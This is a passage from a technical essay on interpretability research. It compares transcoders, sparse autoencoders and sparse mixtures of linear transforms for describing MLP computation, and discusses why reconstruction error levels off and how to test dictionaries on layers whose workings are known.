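These percentages come from different measures and can't be compared across them. Most of the improvement from 63% to 39% could come from shorter paths. The average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while a second score, based on single connections instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If each step had an independent chance of avoiding an error node equal to the second score, the share of paths without errors would be $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ before and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ after, close to the measured 0.37 and 0.61. Since cross-layer transcoders can skip real steps, a shorter path isn't necessarily a better explanation.

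Another common measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The results are hard to compare because some researchers rescale them against a model with the activations set to zero and others against one with the activations set to their average. The results also conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on this measure in three small models. But Shi and colleagues note that in Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries, Google DeepMind reported worse results for transcoders than for SAEs on MLP outputs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

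### Why the error might level off

If the remainder came only from dictionaries that are too small, larger ones should eventually remove it. In results that Shi and colleagues review, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of variance for SAEs with $K$ latents on one layer of Gemma 2 9B as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,K^{-0.317}.$$

The formula gives the following values.

| Latents | Unexplained share |
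|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| 100 million | 19% |
| no limit on size | 18.6% |

Going from one million to 100 million latents would reduce the unexplained share by only about three percentage points. The final value is extrapolated beyond the measured sizes and isn't a proven limit. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit the error of their SAEs.

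Superposed computation could produce a curve that looks flat over a wide range. Suppose each input has three active features, and we design dictionaries of several sizes by hand for the U-AND layer. The smallest has one latent per input feature, and the next two add latents for some pairs of features.

| Dictionary | Latents | Share of squared activation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| one latent per feature | 1,000 | 18% |
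| the same, plus 9,000 pairs | 10,000 | 19% |
| the same, plus 99,000 pairs | 100,000 | about 33% |
| one latent per pair | 499,500 | 98% |

The error that remains at 10,000 latents comes from many equally important functions that the dictionary leaves out. A researcher who stopped there might mistake it for noise, because the tenfold increase to 10,000 would have barely reduced the error. If some ANDs were true much more often than others, a dictionary could include those first, and the error would fall more steadily.

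An error that levels off as the dictionary grows can also have several causes unrelated to computation. A penalty on total activation makes latents activate too weakly even when their directions are right. Latents that never fire, like most of those in the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, reduce the effective size of a dictionary. The activations may also contain a dense component, or features that lie on curves and need many latents to approximate. Gao and colleagues suspected that the activations contain an unstructured component. For random Gaussian data, the part of the error that depends on dictionary size fell by only about 9% for every tenfold increase in latents, compared with about 45% for the activations of GPT-2 Small.

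Engels and colleagues used a linear function of the original activations to predict each SAE's error. As dictionaries grew, with the number of active latents held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank and the rest stayed about the same. The SAE itself may introduce the part that persists, but this measurement can't show whether it does. These studies also fitted SAEs to stored activations, so they can't show how much of the remainder results from functions that an MLP computes with shared neurons.

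A small error wouldn't prove that a dictionary had found the right functions either. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. Another type recovered nearly all of them in the same setting, so the failure is specific to the method. Makelov and colleagues (2025) found that, on data with two true features, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents could have a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. A larger dictionary can therefore have a lower loss without being closer to the true features. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* reports a similar problem in practice, in which SAEs missed the direction that the computation used because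 they had split a feature into several latents.

### Dictionaries of linear maps

One response is to give each unit of the dictionary more to do. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replace an MLP layer with

$$f(x) = \sum_t \sigma(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\; U_tV_t\,x.$$

The vector $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active, as they would for a transcoder latent. An active transform applies a linear map $U_tV_t$ to the input, rather than adding a fixed vector as a latent does. A transform has no feature direction of its own, so researchers have to combine it with an SAE that supplies the features before and after the layer.

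Addition illustrates the advantage. Transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku learned separate latents for individual sums, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. A complete table for two final digits has 100 entries. Suppose instead that the model represents a final digit as an angle, with 36 degrees for each unit. Adding 9 then means turning by 324 degrees, whatever the other digit is. For example, 6 is at 216 degrees, and turning by 324 gives 540, which is the same as 180, the angle for 5. Ten rotations, one for each possible second digit, can replace the table. Lindsey and colleagues cite work suggesting that transformers use this kind of geometry.

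A mixture of transforms can also keep the description of a U-AND layer sparse. Each of the 1,000 input features gets one transform, which is active when that feature is on and copies every other active feature onto the neurons the two share. Each pair appears twice, so the results are halved. This description has 1,000 transforms, compared with 499,500 rules if each pair has its own. In a layer wide enough for 100 active features, 100 transforms would apply instead of 4,950 pairwise rules.

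However, the number of parameters doesn't fall. Each transform acts on about 500 neurons with unrelated weights, so its rank is about 500, and storing 1,000 transforms as $U_tV_t$ takes about 5.5 billion numbers. A transcoder that predicts the 10,000 activations from the 1,000 inputs, with one latent per pair, needs the same amount. There are fewer rules, but someone still has to interpret the large matrix in each one.

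For the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues compared mixtures and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters. With the same number of active units, even the smallest mixtures had a lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computing power. The transcoders' error seemed to level off as they approached their largest size, about 10 million latents, while the mixtures' error did not. The researchers say poor tuning might explain the levelling.

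Counting active units favours the mixtures, though. Their transforms have ranks from 32 to 512, so a single transform can write in up to 512 directions, while a transcoder latent writes in one. At these ranks, a mixture with as many parameters as a transcoder of 10 million latents has about 120,000 transforms. A comparison that accounted for how much each active unit can do might show a smaller advantage for the mixtures.

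The mixtures also matched the layer's Jacobian much better in a separate test on an 18-layer model. Transcoders matched it less well as they grew, while the mixtures were more stable. Part of the reason is that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents. In the U-AND layer, the Jacobian has a rank of about 72 when three features are on, but three AND latents can supply a rank of only 3.

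Interpreting the transforms has been harder than fitting them. People could identify when a transform was active about as easily as they could for a transcoder latent. For example, one transform responded to full stops and another to Spanish text. But it was often unclear what a transform did once active. The researchers first looked for the pairs of SAE features that each transform connected most strongly, but the results were hard to interpret, presumably because of interference weights. Attribution graphs worked better, although some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The researchers describe the method as preliminary.

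Richer units therefore resolve the complaint that transcoders break a general rule into thousands of special cases. But they don't remove the interference between functions that share neurons, and the training objective doesn't require the transforms to match the steps of the original layer.

### A test on a layer with a known answer

Researchers can check a dictionary directly if they know how the layer works. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this with a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder had 3.8 times less error than an SAE fitted to the same outputs, and its decoder vectors were about 50% more similar to the true ones. This supports using transcoders to study computation, but the evidence comes from a model in which each vector belongs to a single neuron.

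The other tests with known answers also don't show whether a dictionary can describe a layer that computes more functions than it has neurons. Olah's layer has two neurons for each absolute value, and he leaves networks with too few neurons "to another day". The XOR network keeps each intermediate value in its own direction. Korznikov and colleagues put many features into few dimensions, but only to store them.

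The 50-neuron network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reverse-engineered would be a good test case, because the codeword of about six neurons for each of its 100 ReLUs is known. Researchers could train transcoders with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 latents on it, from several random starts. A successful transcoder would use about 100 latents, one per function, even when it had more available. Extra latents for common combinations of inputs would show that it had split or memorised the computation.

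To reproduce the computation, a dictionary has to recover the functions and also the network's mistakes, which 100 separate ReLUs don't make. Suppose feature 1 has the value 1, feature 2 has the value −1, and their codewords share one neuron. The two inputs cancel at that neuron, so feature 1 loses about a sixth of its output. A transcoder with a separate latent for each function doesn't reproduce this loss. If the codewords were random sets of six neurons, about 2,750 of the 4,950 pairs of features would share at least one neuron. Reproducing every such error could require thousands of additional latents.

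Researchers would therefore have to decide beforehand how much interference the dictionary should reproduce. If they wanted only the intended functions, they could use the known codewords to calculate the interference and check that it accounts for all the remaining error, even when more features are on than in training. They could then disable individual neurons and check whether the functions that get worse are the ones whose codewords contain those neurons. A dictionary of about 100 latents that passed these checks would, together with the list of codewords, be a faithful sparse description of that layer.

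Testing ANDs would require a separate experiment, since the 50-neuron network never combines its inputs. One could train a network whose later layers need a known list of more ANDs than there are neurons, and check whether a transcoder finds those ANDs without also returning others that are readable but not needed. An untrained layer of the same size would be a useful control, because SAEs can find interpretable latents in random networks too.

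Researchers already have a sparse description of the 50-neuron network, consisting of a list of codewords and three adjustable numbers. If the transcoder failed on this network, that would be evidence against the transcoder, not against the existence of a sparse description.
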